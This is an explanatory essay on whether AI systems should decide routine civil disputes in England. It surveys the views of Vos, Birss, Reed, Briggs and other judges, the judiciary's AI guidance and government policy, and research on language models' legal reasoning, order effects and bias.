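Vos looked for a working model in arbitration, in which the parties choose a private decision-maker by contract. In December 2025 the American Arbitration Association announced an AI arbitrator for two-party construction disputes that the parties are willing to have decided on documents alone. Vos was unsure whether the limit was 25,000 or 50,000 US dollars. The software evaluates the claims and drafts an award, but a human arbitrator reviews it and signs it off, so the AI does not yet make the decision. Vos saw no objection in principle to competent businesses agreeing to such a process, although the losing party might still ask a court to refuse enforcement on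 public policy grounds.

A court cannot rely on a contract in the same way. Vos said that the right to a human judicial decision was so deeply entrenched that only legislation could change it, and he expected disagreement over the details. He left open whether to retain a final appeal to a human judge in every case, although in 2023 he had said that there must always be one.

Under the 2023 conditions, a machine could rule against a homeowner who had never agreed to it, but the homeowner could then appeal. Under the 2026 conditions, the homeowner could refuse a machine decision at the outset, but one who agreed might not be able to take the case to a judge later. A homeowner who owed the money and wanted to delay paying would have good reason to refuse, which would put the joiner back in the queue. The right to refuse protects people well, but it also limits how many cases the machine would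 decide.

### The argument in premises

Vos never laid out his argument formally. Put together from the later speeches, it runs roughly as follows:

1. AI systems will come to decide some routine disputes at least as reliably as judges do.
2. They will do so much faster and at much lower cost.
3. Given that choice, many litigants will trust the machine and prefer it.
4. A court decision is a person's last resort, so nobody should lose the right to a human judge without fully informed consent.
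5. People who do consent may give up that right, provided that legislation allows it.
6. Therefore the law should let consenting parties choose a machine for routine disputes, and should not impose one on anybody else.

The conclusion is a little firmer than anything Vos said, since he usually only predicted that machines would decide some disputes and asked for a debate about the limits. The first three premises are empirical, while the fourth and fifth are judgements about what people are owed. Those judgements rest partly on his reading of Article 6, which the courts may not share. The fifth has some legal support, because European human rights law allows people to waive a court hearing voluntarily, as they do when they agree to arbitration.

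Researchers could test the first premise for damages by giving a system the evidence from decided cases, without the awards, and comparing its figures with the judges'. They would also need several judges to value the same injuries, because if a machine differs from a judge by £2,000, another judge might differ by as much. Disputed facts are harder to test, since a past judgment records what the judge believed, which may not be what happened. Vos acknowledged in Sydney that in most countries nobody had yet built the necessary models or tested them for reliability and bias. He thought they would come in time, and progress in AI since 2022 makes that reasonable to expect, though not certain.

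The second premise holds for the ruling itself but is less certain for the whole case, because the parties would still have to gather evidence and enforce the judgment.

Vos had the least evidence for the third. He pointed to eBay, which he said decides 60 million disputes a year, 90% of them reportedly without human intervention. But eBay's customers accept its process when they use the site, and the sums are usually so small that few people would go to court over them. In Edinburgh he also said that younger people were not hostile to a machine making judicial decisions. He cited a survey about where people get their news, but no research on whether they would trust a machine with their own case. A pilot in which litigants could choose between a machine and a judge would provide much better evidence, particularly if it recorded what the losers thought afterwards.

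The separate argument about human sign-off assumes that checking a machine's draft properly takes much longer than producing it, and that courts will not pay for the time. A court could measure both by recording how long judges spend on each draft and how often they change the result. If both assumptions are true, consent is not enough, because a court could respect the homeowner's refusal of an AI-made decision and then give the case to a judge who approves whatever the machine suggests. Vos called the line between machine-made and machine-assisted decisions the problem he found most difficult, and he did not claim to have solved it.

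### How the press reported it

Journalists often dropped Vos's caveats from their headlines but included some of them in the text. In June 2023 he said that AI "may" take some minor decisions. Global Legal Post's *AI will make judicial decisions with avenue to appeal to humans* changed this to "will", but used "could" in its opening sentence. GB News' *AI machines 'could soon make legally binding decisions' in UK* added "soon", although Vos had given no date. The Law Society of Scotland, which hosted him, strengthened the claim slightly in its summary, *AI and the courts* (2023), by describing AI as "likely" to decide certain types of dispute. The summary also made clear that Vos did not expect AI to replace judges in complex personal cases.

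The least accurate headline followed the Legal Geek speech. Solicitor News' *Master of the Rolls warns* said that AI in courts could decide "human fates within minutes". In the speech, Vos spoke of minutes only for calculating injury damages, and he then explained why he was uneasy about going further.

By 2026 Vos was using stronger language, and press reports were closer to what he said. Local Government Lawyer's *Routine judicial decision-making "will be informed or directed by machines"* quoted the Edinburgh speech accurately in its headline but wrote that AI would "soon" be able to decide routine disputes; "soon" was again the journalist's word. After Sydney, Legal Futures' *Vos* used the phrase "AI judges" for what he had called machine-enabled resolution. This was fair, since he had also said that AI would inevitably be the judicial decision-maker "in some fields in some places". The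 headline of Sinha (2026), *UK judge says AI will decide cases but warns Australia*, left out that limit, but the report included his warning about consent. Legal Cheek's *Public likely to accept AI-made decisions in time, says top judge* (2026) was close to what he said.

### Sir Colin Birss

Vos retired at the end of October 2026, and Sir Colin Birss succeeded him as Master of the Rolls at the start of November, according to the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Master of the Rolls*. Birss had been the judiciary's lead judge for AI since 2023. The Law Gazette took this as a sign that he would continue Vos's interest in the technology.

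On 9 October, shortly before his promotion, he issued the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, under which the courts will adopt AI "to support but not replace judicial decision-making". Rose reports that the responsible judge must review, verify and approve every AI output used in judicial work, and remains fully accountable for it. The judiciary's pilots have covered tasks such as transcription, summaries and chronologies, and Rose lists none in which a machine proposed the result of a case.

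The October statement rules out AI-made decisions in the courts for now, but it governs the tools judges use under present law, whereas Vos was asking whether Parliament should change the law for people who would rather have a machine decide their dispute. He too insisted that lawyers and judges must check whatever AI produces. A judge could consistently support the statement and favour later legislation allowing machine decisions by consent. Birss has said that as Master of the Rolls he wants to consider how to keep civil justice accessible to individuals and small businesses, a concern that was also Vos's main reason for taking machine decisions seriously.

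The statement does put great weight on the kind of approval that Vos thought economic pressure would wear away.

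## Other senior judges' views and the guidance on judges' use of AI

Vos was unusual among senior judges in expecting machines to give rulings. Most of his colleagues who have spoken about AI would let it transcribe, summarise and check, but would leave the decision to a person. A few can imagine a machine deciding a very small or simple dispute. These are personal views, mostly from speeches, and they do not bind district judges. The judiciary's guidance on AI does apply to district judges, but it covers how judges use the software, not which disputes a machine might decide alone.

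### Help with the work but not the ruling

Baroness Carr, the Lady Chief Justice, told the House of Lords Constitution Committee in June 2026 that AI would be "doing the laundry so that judges can do the art". According to the Law Gazette, she called herself cautiously positive. She gave examples from the effort to clear the Crown Court backlog. Software could identify cases that are ready for trial and court centres with room to hear them, and might later predict which cases will collapse before a full trial, as listing officers already do. This work is more consequential than "laundry" suggests, because a bad prediction can deprive someone of a trial date, but an officer can correct it before anyone has lost a case.

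Dame Victoria Sharp, the President of the King's Bench Division of the High Court, gave fuller reasons for the same position in *Artificial Reason and Algorithmic Process* (Sharp, 2025). She cited Sir Edward Coke, the judge who told James I that the king could not decide a land dispute himself. Coke said that natural intelligence was not enough, because the law took long study and experience to learn. That argument is awkward to use against a language model, which may have processed more law reports than any judge could read.

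Sharp's better argument is about reasons. A judge writes down why one side won, and an appeal court can test those reasons. If someone asks a language model to explain its answer, the model runs a new computation that may be unrelated to the one that produced the answer. A homeowner who lost a case decided by such a system could appeal against the explanation, but would have no assurance that it showed how the system had reached its decision.

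She also asked who would be responsible for a machine's ruling: the judge who adopted it, the programmers, or the government that supplied the system. She feared a closed loop, in which AI rulings enter the case law and later systems learn from them, until the law no longer reflects the society it governs. That danger is remote in the joiner's case, since a district judge's finding about a worktop sets no precedent, but it would be serious in the appeal courts. Sharp thought some people would object even to a program that predicted every judge's decision perfectly, because nobody would be judging.

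Lord Sumption, a retired Supreme Court justice, also thinks AI should assist judges but not replace them. Irish Legal News' *Lord Sumption warns AI should never replace human judges* summarises an article in which he accepted that AI can help a judge work through the mass of documents in a complex fraud case. He wanted judges to check its output for nuance and moral sensitivity as well as accuracy, and he thought a machine lacked the empathy that judging requires. Empathy matters more in criminal sentencing or a custody dispute than in a dispute over the price of a worktop. He also argued that people will accept defeat less readily from a machine than from a human being, a concern that applies to every kind of case. Vos predicted that they would get used to it. Neither had evidence from litigants who had lost a real case decided by a machine.

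### Sir Colin Birss and the repayment formula

Birss, now Master of the Rolls, was the first of these judges to describe using a chatbot himself. In September 2023, when he was deputy head of civil justice, he told a Law Society conference that he had asked ChatGPT to summarise an area of law for a judgment. He put ChatGPT's paragraph into the judgment. Ashfords' *Lord Justice of Appeal uses ChatGPT and put it in his judgment* (2023) quotes him as saying that he already knew the answer because he was about to write the paragraph himself.

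ChatGPT gave Birss a description of settled law and had no part in deciding who won, though the headline of The Independent's *Judge admits using ‘jolly useful’ ChatGPT to write court ruling* made its role sound larger. A later article in the Law Gazette presented Birss as an early model of responsible use because he chose a task he could check from his own knowledge and took responsibility for the result. His method is harder to apply to unfamiliar law. A district judge who meets an unfamiliar point between two small claims has more reason to want such a paragraph but is less able to spot its errors.

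Birss has also defended a decision that a computer makes with no judge involved. Rule 14.6 leaves a court officer to set the instalments on an admitted debt, but Online Civil Money Claims gave this task to a computer. Birss (2024) explained in *Future Visions of Justice* that under the paper system, a member of staff read the debtor's form, applied a formula from a sheet of paper and drew up the order. The staff member had no discretion, and the courts had never clearly published the formula. The designers of the online service found that different parts of the court system had accidentally been using two slightly different formulae, so two debtors with the same income could have received different orders depending on which office handled their forms.

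The rule committee chose one formula and annexed it to the practice direction for the online service, and the computer applied it automatically. Anyone dissatisfied with the order could apply for a rehearing by a judge. Birss pointed out that automation had made the system more transparent, because the debtor could now read the formula. He added that, as far as he knew, it had caused no difficulty and attracted little comment. But he gave no figure for how many people had applied for a rehearing, and debtors' silence is weak evidence that the orders were right.

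Birss did not use the example to argue for AI-made decisions. He said the formula is simple arithmetic, far less complex than a language model. He also warned lawyers against relying on the claim that machines will never manage certain tasks, which history suggests is usually a mistake. A century ago "computer" was a job title, held by the women who classified stars at Harvard, but Birss thought "judge" would still mean a person, because public trust depends on people making the decisions. Like Briggs's position in 2015, this does not depend on the machine being less accurate.

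Birss wanted every judge to receive a short AI-written summary with each new case. He compared it to the sound on a mobile phone, which loses some of the voice but leaves the words clear. He argued that errors would not matter, because the summary would have served its purpose by the time the judge had listened to both sides. This is persuasive where there is a hearing, because the joiner could mention anything the summary left out. But when a small claim is decided on the documents alone, the parties have no hearing at which to correct the summary.

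### Judges who leave room for small disputes

In *Oral Hearings in the United Kingdom Courts*, a speech in Japan, Lord Reed (2023), the President of the Supreme Court, said he was less interested in whether AI could ever match a High Court judge than in whether it should decide cases and, if so, which ones. He had little doubt that society values human decision-making for its own sake, for its transparency, accountability and legitimacy. But he accepted that efficiency, consistency and perhaps economy might outweigh those values in some circumstances, which he did not specify.

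Reed counted rule-based programs such as the repayment formula as a basic form of AI, but noted that Lord Sales, another Supreme Court justice, does not. In a 2019 lecture on algorithms and the law, Sales focused mainly on government departments that let software make decisions about citizens. He suggested that an expert public body examine such programs before officials used them.

Reed worried that once a court relies on software to recommend sentences, there may be no sentences by unaided judges left to compare its recommendations with, and that judges may lose the ability to notice a bad result, like children who have only ever used calculators. The same would happen if machines assessed all the damages in routine injury claims. A court could guard against this by sending a random sample of cases to judges who had not seen the machine's figure, though that would use up some of the time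 it hoped to save.

Reed's account of eBay also weakens Vos's use of it as evidence that people will trust machine decisions. Reed says that online forms guide the buyer and seller, who usually settle, and that the 10% or so who cannot agree may go to a human mediator. If so, eBay shows that software can help people reach agreement, but not that they will accept a machine's ruling.

He held the same view in 2025. In *Timely, Inclusive and Transparent Justice*, Reed (2025) told judges from Latin America, Spain and Portugal that he was not suggesting AI should replace the civil courts, though too many people found those courts out of reach. Someone in one country had argued to him for using machines because AI has no nephews to favour. That argument carries less weight in England, where nepotism among judges is not a usual complaint about the County Court.

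By February 2026 Reed sounded more worried. Botsford (2026), in *Supreme Court president raises alarm over AI deciding legal cases*, reports that he asked students whether they would trust the law if AI had ruled against them in a dispute over their child. He suspected they would not, and said that AI without proper checks could destroy trust in the courts. He also mentioned the 87 pages the Supreme Court had needed to settle the meaning of "woman" in equality law. Both examples are very different from disputes over a parking ticket or an unpaid invoice, so they do not show what he would think of AI deciding those.

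Later that year Lord Reed told Summan, in *Lord Reed reflects on UKSC Glasgow sitting, changing times and AI*, that the courts would have to embrace AI, partly because litigants' use of it was already increasing the lower courts' caseload. He meant tools for judges, tailored to the courts and separate from public chatbots. Reed is due to retire in January 2027.

In 2015 Lord Briggs insisted that only a judge should decide a claim, but he has since moved further than Reed. In *AI and Civil Justice*, Briggs (2026) called using AI in place of judges a "democratic question" for the public, and taxpayers in particular, to answer. He guessed that the average taxpayer might be happy for a robot to decide a dispute over a second-hand kettle sold on eBay, but thought they would still want a human to decide a case that threatened their liberty, home, access to their children or financial survival.

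Briggs raised the question because he expected a "tsunami" of small and medium claims. People can now get free legal advice and a passable claim from a chatbot in seconds, while court staff and judges take far longer just to read the result. Ten years ago the civil courts made a surplus of about £100 million a year, which might have paid for more judges, but the pandemic wiped it out and it has not returned. The Supreme Court's *UNISON* ruling would be an obstacle to raising fees to hold back the claims. He thought AI confined to summaries, research and proofreading would not raise productivity nearly enough.

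Briggs believes that human judges have a central and mainly irreplaceable role, and he did not say that he wanted robot judges. He urged judges to identify their irreplaceable qualities and promote them to the public. He did not think that a judge's signature would resolve the difficulty. He doubted that litigants would be getting the human decision they expected if the judge only approved an AI system's plan and reviewed its draft judgment, and he wondered how long judges who only reviewed drafts would keep their skills.

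Briggs's distinction between cases involving a kettle and cases involving a home is harder to express as a sum of money. The joiner's £2,400 claim might annoy one homeowner and start another's insolvency, and the claim form would look the same. Asking taxpayers is also a problem, because most of them are not being sued, and people who never expect to need a hearing may put a low value on it. Daniel Cameron of the polling company Ipsos, who spoke alongside Reed in February, said the British public was really concerned about AI replacing human judgement. Briggs offered his view about the kettle as a guess, though he may still be right.

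Mrs Justice Joanna Smith, a High Court judge, told a London conference in June that there was "definitely scope" for AI in decision-making, and gave straightforward traffic or parking disputes as examples (Janes, 2026, *High Court Judge Says AI Could Be Used In Simple Cases*). Parking companies bring many County Court claims, so these disputes are a sensible place to consider using AI, though it would be useful only when the driver answers the claim, perhaps by saying that a hedge hid the sign.

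### The guidance since 2023

The judiciary first published guidance on AI in December 2023, about a year after ChatGPT's launch, and revised it in April 2025 and again on 31 October 2025. In April 2026 Birss still described the October version as current in a speech to City solicitors, *Legal professional privilege in the Age of AI* (Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, 2026). The position statement he issued in October 2025 was additional to the guidance.

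Under the guidance, individual judges decide whether to use AI. Those who do remain personally responsible for everything that goes out in their name. They must also be sure that any system they use is secure. Putting case papers into a public chatbot could break data protection law, and the chatbot's owner might train later versions on them.

At first, judges had few secure AI tools. By April 2026, Birss said, they had two: a protected version of Microsoft's Copilot, which every judge in England and Wales can use, and a system that HMCTS and the Ministry of Justice developed in-house. The judges' training body provides online guidance, webinars on subjects such as deepfakes, and a library of Copilot prompts.

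The guidance treats summarising and administrative work as suitable uses of AI but discourages judges from relying on it for legal research or analysis. Sharp quotes its warning that current systems "do not produce convincing analysis or reasoning". The software has been improving too quickly for that warning to stay accurate, and the judiciary will need another reason for the restriction if the analysis becomes convincing. Judges must check that any information from an AI tool is accurate before relying on it. They must also allow for bias in the tool's training data, and the guidance refers them to the Equal Treatment Bench Book, the judiciary's manual on fair treatment.

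When Birss has finished a judgment, he gives it to Copilot and asks for any internal inconsistencies. He rejects some of its suggestions but has clarified his wording in response to others. Judges also use AI to prepare anonymised versions of judgments, especially in family cases. Some told Birss that it had flagged combinations of harmless-looking details that might let a neighbour identify the family.

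In both uses, the judge has already decided the case. A summary written before the decision is riskier, because checking it for omissions means reading the documents it was meant to save the judge from reading.

Brazil has put more of its guidance on judges' use of AI into binding rules. Briggs describes a regulation from March 2025 that strongly favours tools supplied by the courts and requires judges to train before using any AI. Brazilian judges may choose whether to mention AI in a decision, but the court's internal system must record its use automatically. A similar log in England would let researchers see how often judges use AI, and whether parties appeal more often when they do, without requiring judges to mention it in their decisions.

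### *VP Evans v HMRC*

Judge McNall voluntarily wrote several such paragraphs in 2025. He sat in the tax chamber of the First-tier Tribunal, which hears appeals against decisions of the tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC). In *VP Evans v HMRC* he decided a procedural application on both sides' written arguments, without a hearing. No witness gave evidence, and he did not have to decide whether anyone was telling the truth.

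McNall used AI to summarise the documents. Whittaker explains in *AI and the Civil Justice System* that McNall treated the summaries only as a first draft and satisfied himself that they were accurate. McNall did not use the software for legal research, so he avoided the invented cases that had embarrassed some lawyers. He wrote that he alone weighed the arguments and decided the terms of the order.

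He acknowledged that judges do not generally have to describe the preparatory work behind a decision. But he had not used AI in a decision before, and he thought it appropriate to say what he had done. He also relied on a practice direction from the Senior President of Tribunals, which encouraged tribunals to make full use of available tools to produce decisions quickly.

This was about as safe a case as McNall could have chosen, because everything relevant was on paper and he could compare each summary with its source. The joiner's claim would be harder, because summarising eighty pages of messages fairly requires some judgement about which ones matter. There was no hearing, so only McNall checked the summaries before he ruled, and Birss's tolerance of small errors would be least safe in that situation. The parties could at least read in the published decision that he had used AI, and they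 knew the documents well enough to notice if he had misdescribed them.

They could do this only because he told them. Sumption thinks the courts must be open about any use of AI, and Briggs has asked whether the rules should require judges to disclose when they use AI in drafting judgments. The losing party would learn little from a bare statement that a judge "used AI". McNall's account is useful because he separated the summaries from the research and the reasoning, and a disclosure rule could require other judges to do the same.

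### The AI Action Plan for Justice and government policy

In its *AI Action Plan for Justice*, published on 31 July 2025, the Ministry of Justice planned to spread AI through the courts, prisons and probation, with a specialist Justice AI Unit leading the work. Solicitor News called the plan one of the most ambitious attempts yet to build AI into a national justice system, but noted that it did not extend to automating judges' decisions.

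Most of the reported progress has been in office work. Irish Legal News' *England* describes plans by David Lammy, the Lord Chancellor, to use AI to transcribe hearings, anonymise court documents and summarise judgments, and to test a listing tool in place of manual scheduling. In a written answer in March 2026, *HM Courts and Tribunals Service*, the courts minister named Preston and Isleworth among the courts piloting the listing tool and said that people oversaw all the pilots (Sackman, 2026). In June, according to Dunton (2026), in *Lammy*, the Lord Chancellor said the ministry's use of AI was on course to save tens of thousands of staff days a year. His forecast covers the whole department, including a transcription tool for probation officers, and does not show how much sooner a district judge might hear the joiner's case.

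Ministers and officials take much the same view of AI-made rulings as most of the judges. Lammy said in June that "we are not in a place where we want AI agents adjudicating". HMCTS wrote the same month, in *Using artificial intelligence to improve justice services* (O’Reilly, 2026), that AI may in future assist with some aspects of judicial decision-making, but will not replace the judge in "final determinations". Government policy therefore rules out an AI-made decision on the joiner's claim, whether or not the homeowner could appeal.

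It leaves more room for AI below that level. A system that drafted a complete judgment for a judge to sign would arguably count as assistance. The words "final determinations" also do not cover procedural decisions. Reed recalled that Vos had once suggested letting AI decide whether to extend a time limit by a few days, though a missed deadline can end someone's claim. Under one of the nine principles that HMCTS has adopted, AI will not make decisions "where it is essential to have human oversight", which implies that oversight is not essential for some decisions. HMCTS does not say which, though another principle requires accessible ways to challenge an AI system's output.

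Sarah Sackman, the courts minister, has been more willing than Lammy to discuss what might come later. According to the Law Gazette, she told a conference in Toronto in 2025 that the government had to start considering how and when AI should make court decisions. She could imagine such decisions becoming the norm, perhaps in ten years, but not during the current Parliament. She was fairly sure that machines would be able to decide cases, and wanted a debate about whether they should and what people would lose if they did.

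## Objections to AI-made decisions, the replies and the evidence

Some objections to AI-made decisions would weaken if the software improved, but others, such as the loss of a hearing before a person, would apply even to a system that never made a mistake. Researchers have mostly tested for error and bias, nearly always with written questions of law. The joiner and the homeowner agree about the law but disagree about what happened in a kitchen, so even good test results are limited evidence of how well a system would decide their case.

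### Invented cases and other errors of law

Many English lawyers associate AI with invented cases. In *R (Ayinde) v Haringey London Borough Council*, a homeless man challenged the council's failure to house him, and his barrister's written grounds cited five cases that did not exist. The council's lawyers could not find them and asked for copies. In June 2025 Dame Victoria Sharp and another judge considered the case together with an £89 million claim against a Qatari bank, in which 18 of the 45 authorities cited were false. The claimant in the bank case had done the research himself with AI, and his solicitor had relied on his research. The barrister in *Ayinde* denied using AI but could not satisfactorily explain the false citations to the court. The court referred the lawyers to their regulators and warned that others might face contempt proceedings.

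*Ayinde* is about lawyers' duty to check what they file. It shows that false law can look convincing enough to get past qualified people, but not how often a system built for a court, with access to a full database of judgments, would invent a case. A program can check whether a citation exists, so invented cases are much easier to catch than real cases described wrongly. But false citations may go unnoticed in cases without lawyers. The council's legal team found the ones in *Ayinde*, but neither the joiner nor the homeowner would know where to look.

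In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), models of GPT-4.1's generation took the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber and averaged 72% for factual correctness and less than 40% for legal reasoning. Current models are far better, so such figures are now mainly of historical interest. But the examiners' remark that a non-expert could have mistaken the best scripts for professional work still matters.

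More recent results depend heavily on the country. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), human experts found 41.8% of the answers from 15 models useful to a practising lawyer and rated the answers 2.85 out of 5 on average for legal adequacy. The best models presumably did better than these averages. Models also have many more documents to learn from on English law than on Colombian law. But district judges give most of their small claims rulings orally and nobody publishes them, so there are fewer documents on disputes over things like kitchens and parking tickets than the number of cases would suggest.

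Thorough reasoning may also be a poor guide to whether a ruling is right. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) tested models on cases from the European Court of Human Rights, and three people scored 60 of the outputs. There was almost no correlation (0.08) between how comprehensive the reasoning was and whether the model predicted the court's decision. The sample was small, and a model that disagrees with a court is not necessarily wrong. Still, the finding supports Sharp's worry about reasons, because an appeal judge who read only a machine's thorough explanation would have little idea whether to doubt the result.

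The same researchers asked three models to grade the work. The models agreed with one another far more than the human graders did, but the researchers concluded that the models were following a shared pattern rather than human judgement. A court therefore could not assume that a second AI system would catch the first one's mistakes.

### The same case before judges and machines

The most direct comparisons come from two American experiments in which researchers gave fictional cases to federal judges and later to language models. The researchers wrote four versions of the first case, an appeal in a war crimes trial, changing whether the defendant seemed sympathetic and whether the lower court had followed precedent. The decisions of 31 judges varied with sympathy for the defendant but not with the precedent. Among 91 law students, the pattern was reversed.

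Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave the case to OpenAI's GPT-4o. Like the students, it followed precedent and ignored sympathy. Posner and Saran reworded their instructions to make it decide more like the judges, but this did not work.

The second case was a car accident, and the question was which American state's law should govern the claim. Klerman and Spamann (2022), in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, gave 61 federal judges 50 minutes each to decide it. They varied the state connected with the accident, the party who deserved more sympathy, and whether the court sat in a state that used a firm rule for choosing the law or one that used a looser standard. They found only weak evidence that the law influenced the judges.

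Posner and his collaborators later gave this problem to newer models. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro reached the legally correct answer in every version. The University of Chicago Law School's report of Posner's April 2026 public lecture, *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, adds that the human judges had been inconsistent and had sometimes got the facts or the law wrong.

This impressive result counts against the claim that software cannot apply law reliably. But the researchers counted any departure from the law as an error, and a judge applying a loose standard may depart from the obvious reading deliberately. They also supplied the facts, so they did not test fact-finding. In the joiner's case the law is easy, because the Consumer Rights Act 2015 requires reasonable care and skill and both sides know it. The hard part is establishing who measured the worktop wrongly. A comparable test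 of fact-finding would give judges and models the same eighty pages of messages and photographs from a dispute in which the researchers knew for certain who had made the mistake. Researchers could stage such disputes, although it would be expensive.

### Rigid application of rules

Posner does not treat the models' perfect score as a reason to appoint them as judges. In his lecture he noted that law students also apply rules rigidly, and asked, "Would you want law students to be judges?" He thinks experienced judges adjust the law to circumstances in ways they do not acknowledge in their written judgments. A language model learns from those judgments, so it may reproduce the judges' stated reasoning without the adjustments.

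A homeowner sued in the County Court might file a defence two days late after a week in hospital, and find that a default judgment has already been entered. The rules allow a judge to set aside the judgment for a "good reason", and most people would want a judge who could recognise one. A system that treated the deadline as nearly absolute would be consistent but often unfair. It would also tend to favour companies that write their own contracts and issue claims in bulk, since they rarely miss a deadline.

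There is some evidence that models turn flexible standards into fixed rules. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) compared people's answers with those of 26 models on 25 questions about what is reasonable, such as how long a traffic stop should last or when a parent may leave a child alone. The models' typical answers were usually within the human range, but the models' answers varied much less than people's. On a question about a landlord's notice, most of the models gave the same number, 24. People disagreed because what is reasonable depends on the circumstances, and a judge would normally ask about those before answering.

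It is less clear that human judges would be more merciful. The 31 judges in the war crimes case responded to sympathy, but the 61 judges in the accident case did not, so American judges' supposed leniency may depend on the type of case or on chance. Sympathy for one party can also harm the other. If a district judge lets the homeowner off £300 because the homeowner seems decent and short of money, the joiner loses that money. Parliament could set rules for when a machine should make allowances, as it already requires courts to consider a debtor's means, but it would have to anticipate every relevant circumstance, such as a hospital stay or a bereavement.

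### Who writes the better argument

A judge has to be open to persuasion without being too easily swayed. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, tested whether models can strike this balance. They used 15 appeals on which the judges had split, including the five most recent split decisions of the Court of Appeal of England and Wales. Four models of differing ability wrote 1,200 arguments for the two sides. In each of about 24,000 trials, the researchers gave one of 20 model set-ups the facts of a case and one argument from each side, and asked who should win.

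The advocates were assigned to sides at random, so each should have won half the time if only the merits mattered. The stronger advocates typically won between 58% and 71% of their cases, depending on which model was judging. The strongest advocate won between 63% and more than 90% of its cases against the weakest.

Suttle and Lillis also reversed the order of the parties and their arguments in some trials, which should make no legal difference. This changed the result in 11% to 58% of those trials, depending on the model. The large commercial models were the most consistent, at 11% to 18%. When given no arguments, those models gave their usual answer at least 89% of the time, so randomness explains only part of the effect.

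These were deliberately hard cases, and a model would presumably be more consistent about an unpaid invoice that nobody seriously disputed. The models date from late 2025. The researchers did not test human judges on the same arguments, and other experiments have found that the order of evidence affects judges too. Good advocacy helps in every court. The models also seemed to respond to substance as well as style. An advocate given the arguments that the real lawyers had used beat an otherwise identical advocate in all eight match-ups, though by small margins.

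The findings suggest that a court could cheaply guard against order effects by running every case twice, once with the homeowner first and once with the joiner first, and sending it to a judge if the results differed. On Suttle and Lillis's figures for the best models, about 11% of hard cases would go to a judge. Running the case twice would not help a homeowner who writes badly and faces a company with polished submissions, because the system might favour the company in both orders. A district judge can ask the homeowner what a muddled paragraph means. A conversational AI system might do this too, but Suttle and Lillis's AI judges had to decide on what they received.

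The evidence itself may also come from AI. According to Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use"* (2026), the Civil Justice Council has recommended that people declare any use of AI in preparing witness statements and expert reports. The court would then know that software had helped to write a witness's account, but not whether the account was true.

### Bias

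In *AI in our Justice System* (2025), JUSTICE sets out the usual concern about bias. A system that learns from past decisions may learn past discrimination, and the unfairness can reinforce itself if the system's own rulings become training data. JUSTICE adds that the justice system has more gaps in its data than any other public service, and that nobody should treat court judgments as absolute truth. Judges see only what the parties show them, and appeal courts overturn some of their decisions.

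*Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* reports that the models gave answers more favourable to governments and corporations than people did. Their answers were also closest to those of respondents who were white, male, older and better educated. The researchers treated these as initial findings that needed more work. Such bias matters particularly in the County Court because most claims there are between an organisation and an individual, so even a slight lean towards companies would affect many people.

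Replacing a human judge with a machine may still reduce bias, because researchers can test a machine in ways no judge would tolerate. They could submit the joiner's claim a thousand times, changing only the name, the postcode or a few grammatical mistakes, and compare the results. JUSTICE accepts that AI can also help find bias in human decisions, and cites American researchers who used software to measure judges' attitudes to gender from the language of their opinions.

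Testing with invented names would not show whether real claimants from one ethnic group do worse. To find that out, the courts need to know claimants' ethnicity. Natalie Byrom, a researcher who advised HMCTS on its data, recommended in 2019 that it collect information on users' characteristics so that outsiders could see whether online services treated groups differently. HMCTS would need the same information to judge an AI system, and could usefully start by examining the human decisions it already has.

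### A hearing before a person

The Bar Council's old objection to deciding disputed facts without live witnesses assumes that judges learn something from watching people speak, but they may learn less than they think. Psychologists have repeatedly found that people detect lies from behaviour only slightly better than chance. In *Gestmin v Credit Suisse* (2013), Mr Justice Leggatt, later a Supreme Court judge, warned that memory is unreliable and said judges in commercial cases should base their findings mainly on documents and known facts. He still valued cross-examination, largely as a way to test the documents. If the joiner claims to have measured the worktop twice, a judge can ask why the order form shows a different length.

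An AI system might ask that question by text or voice. The homeowner would then lose the chance to be heard by a person, which some philosophers think matters even if the answer is the same. Afrouzi argues in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster* that a machine could accurately predict a good judge's decision and still not give a valid judgment, because its output would come from correlations, such as patterns of syntax in legal texts, rather than the reasons that ought to decide the case.

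One reply is that a ruling should be judged by the reasons it gives, whoever or whatever wrote them. If the ruling explains correctly why the contract required a longer worktop, the homeowner has a reason to pay. The war crimes experiment suggests that human judges' published reasons may not be their real ones either. This reply works best for points of law, which anyone can check. When the only reason given is that the joiner's account is more believable, the reader has to trust whoever formed that belief.

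Posner has a different reason for wanting a person to decide when the two sides' cases are evenly balanced. If the decision amounts to tossing a coin, he wants a human to toss it so that other people can dispute the result. A judge's decision can be challenged on appeal, and the judge can be criticised by name and, in extreme cases, removed. A homeowner who narrowly loses a case decided by a machine can blame only the organisation that installed it. In a dispute over a £600 worktop, that may not trouble many people, and some could reasonably prefer an early answer.

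### The Post Office convictions

SCL's *Justice UK publishes report about AI in the justice system* (2025) notes that JUSTICE cited the Horizon and Dutch child benefits scandals as warnings. In the Dutch case, officials falsely accused thousands of people. In Britain, the Post Office's accounting system, Horizon, often showed false shortfalls in branch accounts, and the Post Office demanded the money from the sub-postmasters who ran the branches. Between 1999 and 2015, courts in the United Kingdom convicted more than 900 people in cases that relied on Horizon. Parliament quashed most of the remaining convictions by statute in 2024.

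The courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless someone produced evidence otherwise. Sub-postmasters could rarely produce it, because the Post Office and its supplier, Fujitsu, held the records of Horizon's faults and failed to disclose them.

The civil courts also accepted wrong figures from the Post Office's Horizon software. Lee Castleton, a sub-postmaster in Bridlington who had no lawyer, told the High Court that the software had caused his shortfall. In 2007 the judge accepted the Horizon figures and ordered him to pay about £25,000, and the Post Office's costs of £321,000 bankrupted him.

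Horizon contained no AI and never decided a case. People chose to prosecute, people concealed the faults, and human judges and juries gave the verdicts. The scandal is therefore at least as much a criticism of human courts as of machines. A system able to compare hundreds of files might have noticed how many honest-looking people were reporting the same inexplicable losses, which each judge saw only once. (It would then have needed to show that material to both sides, since a fair decision cannot rest on evidence the parties have had no chance to answer.)

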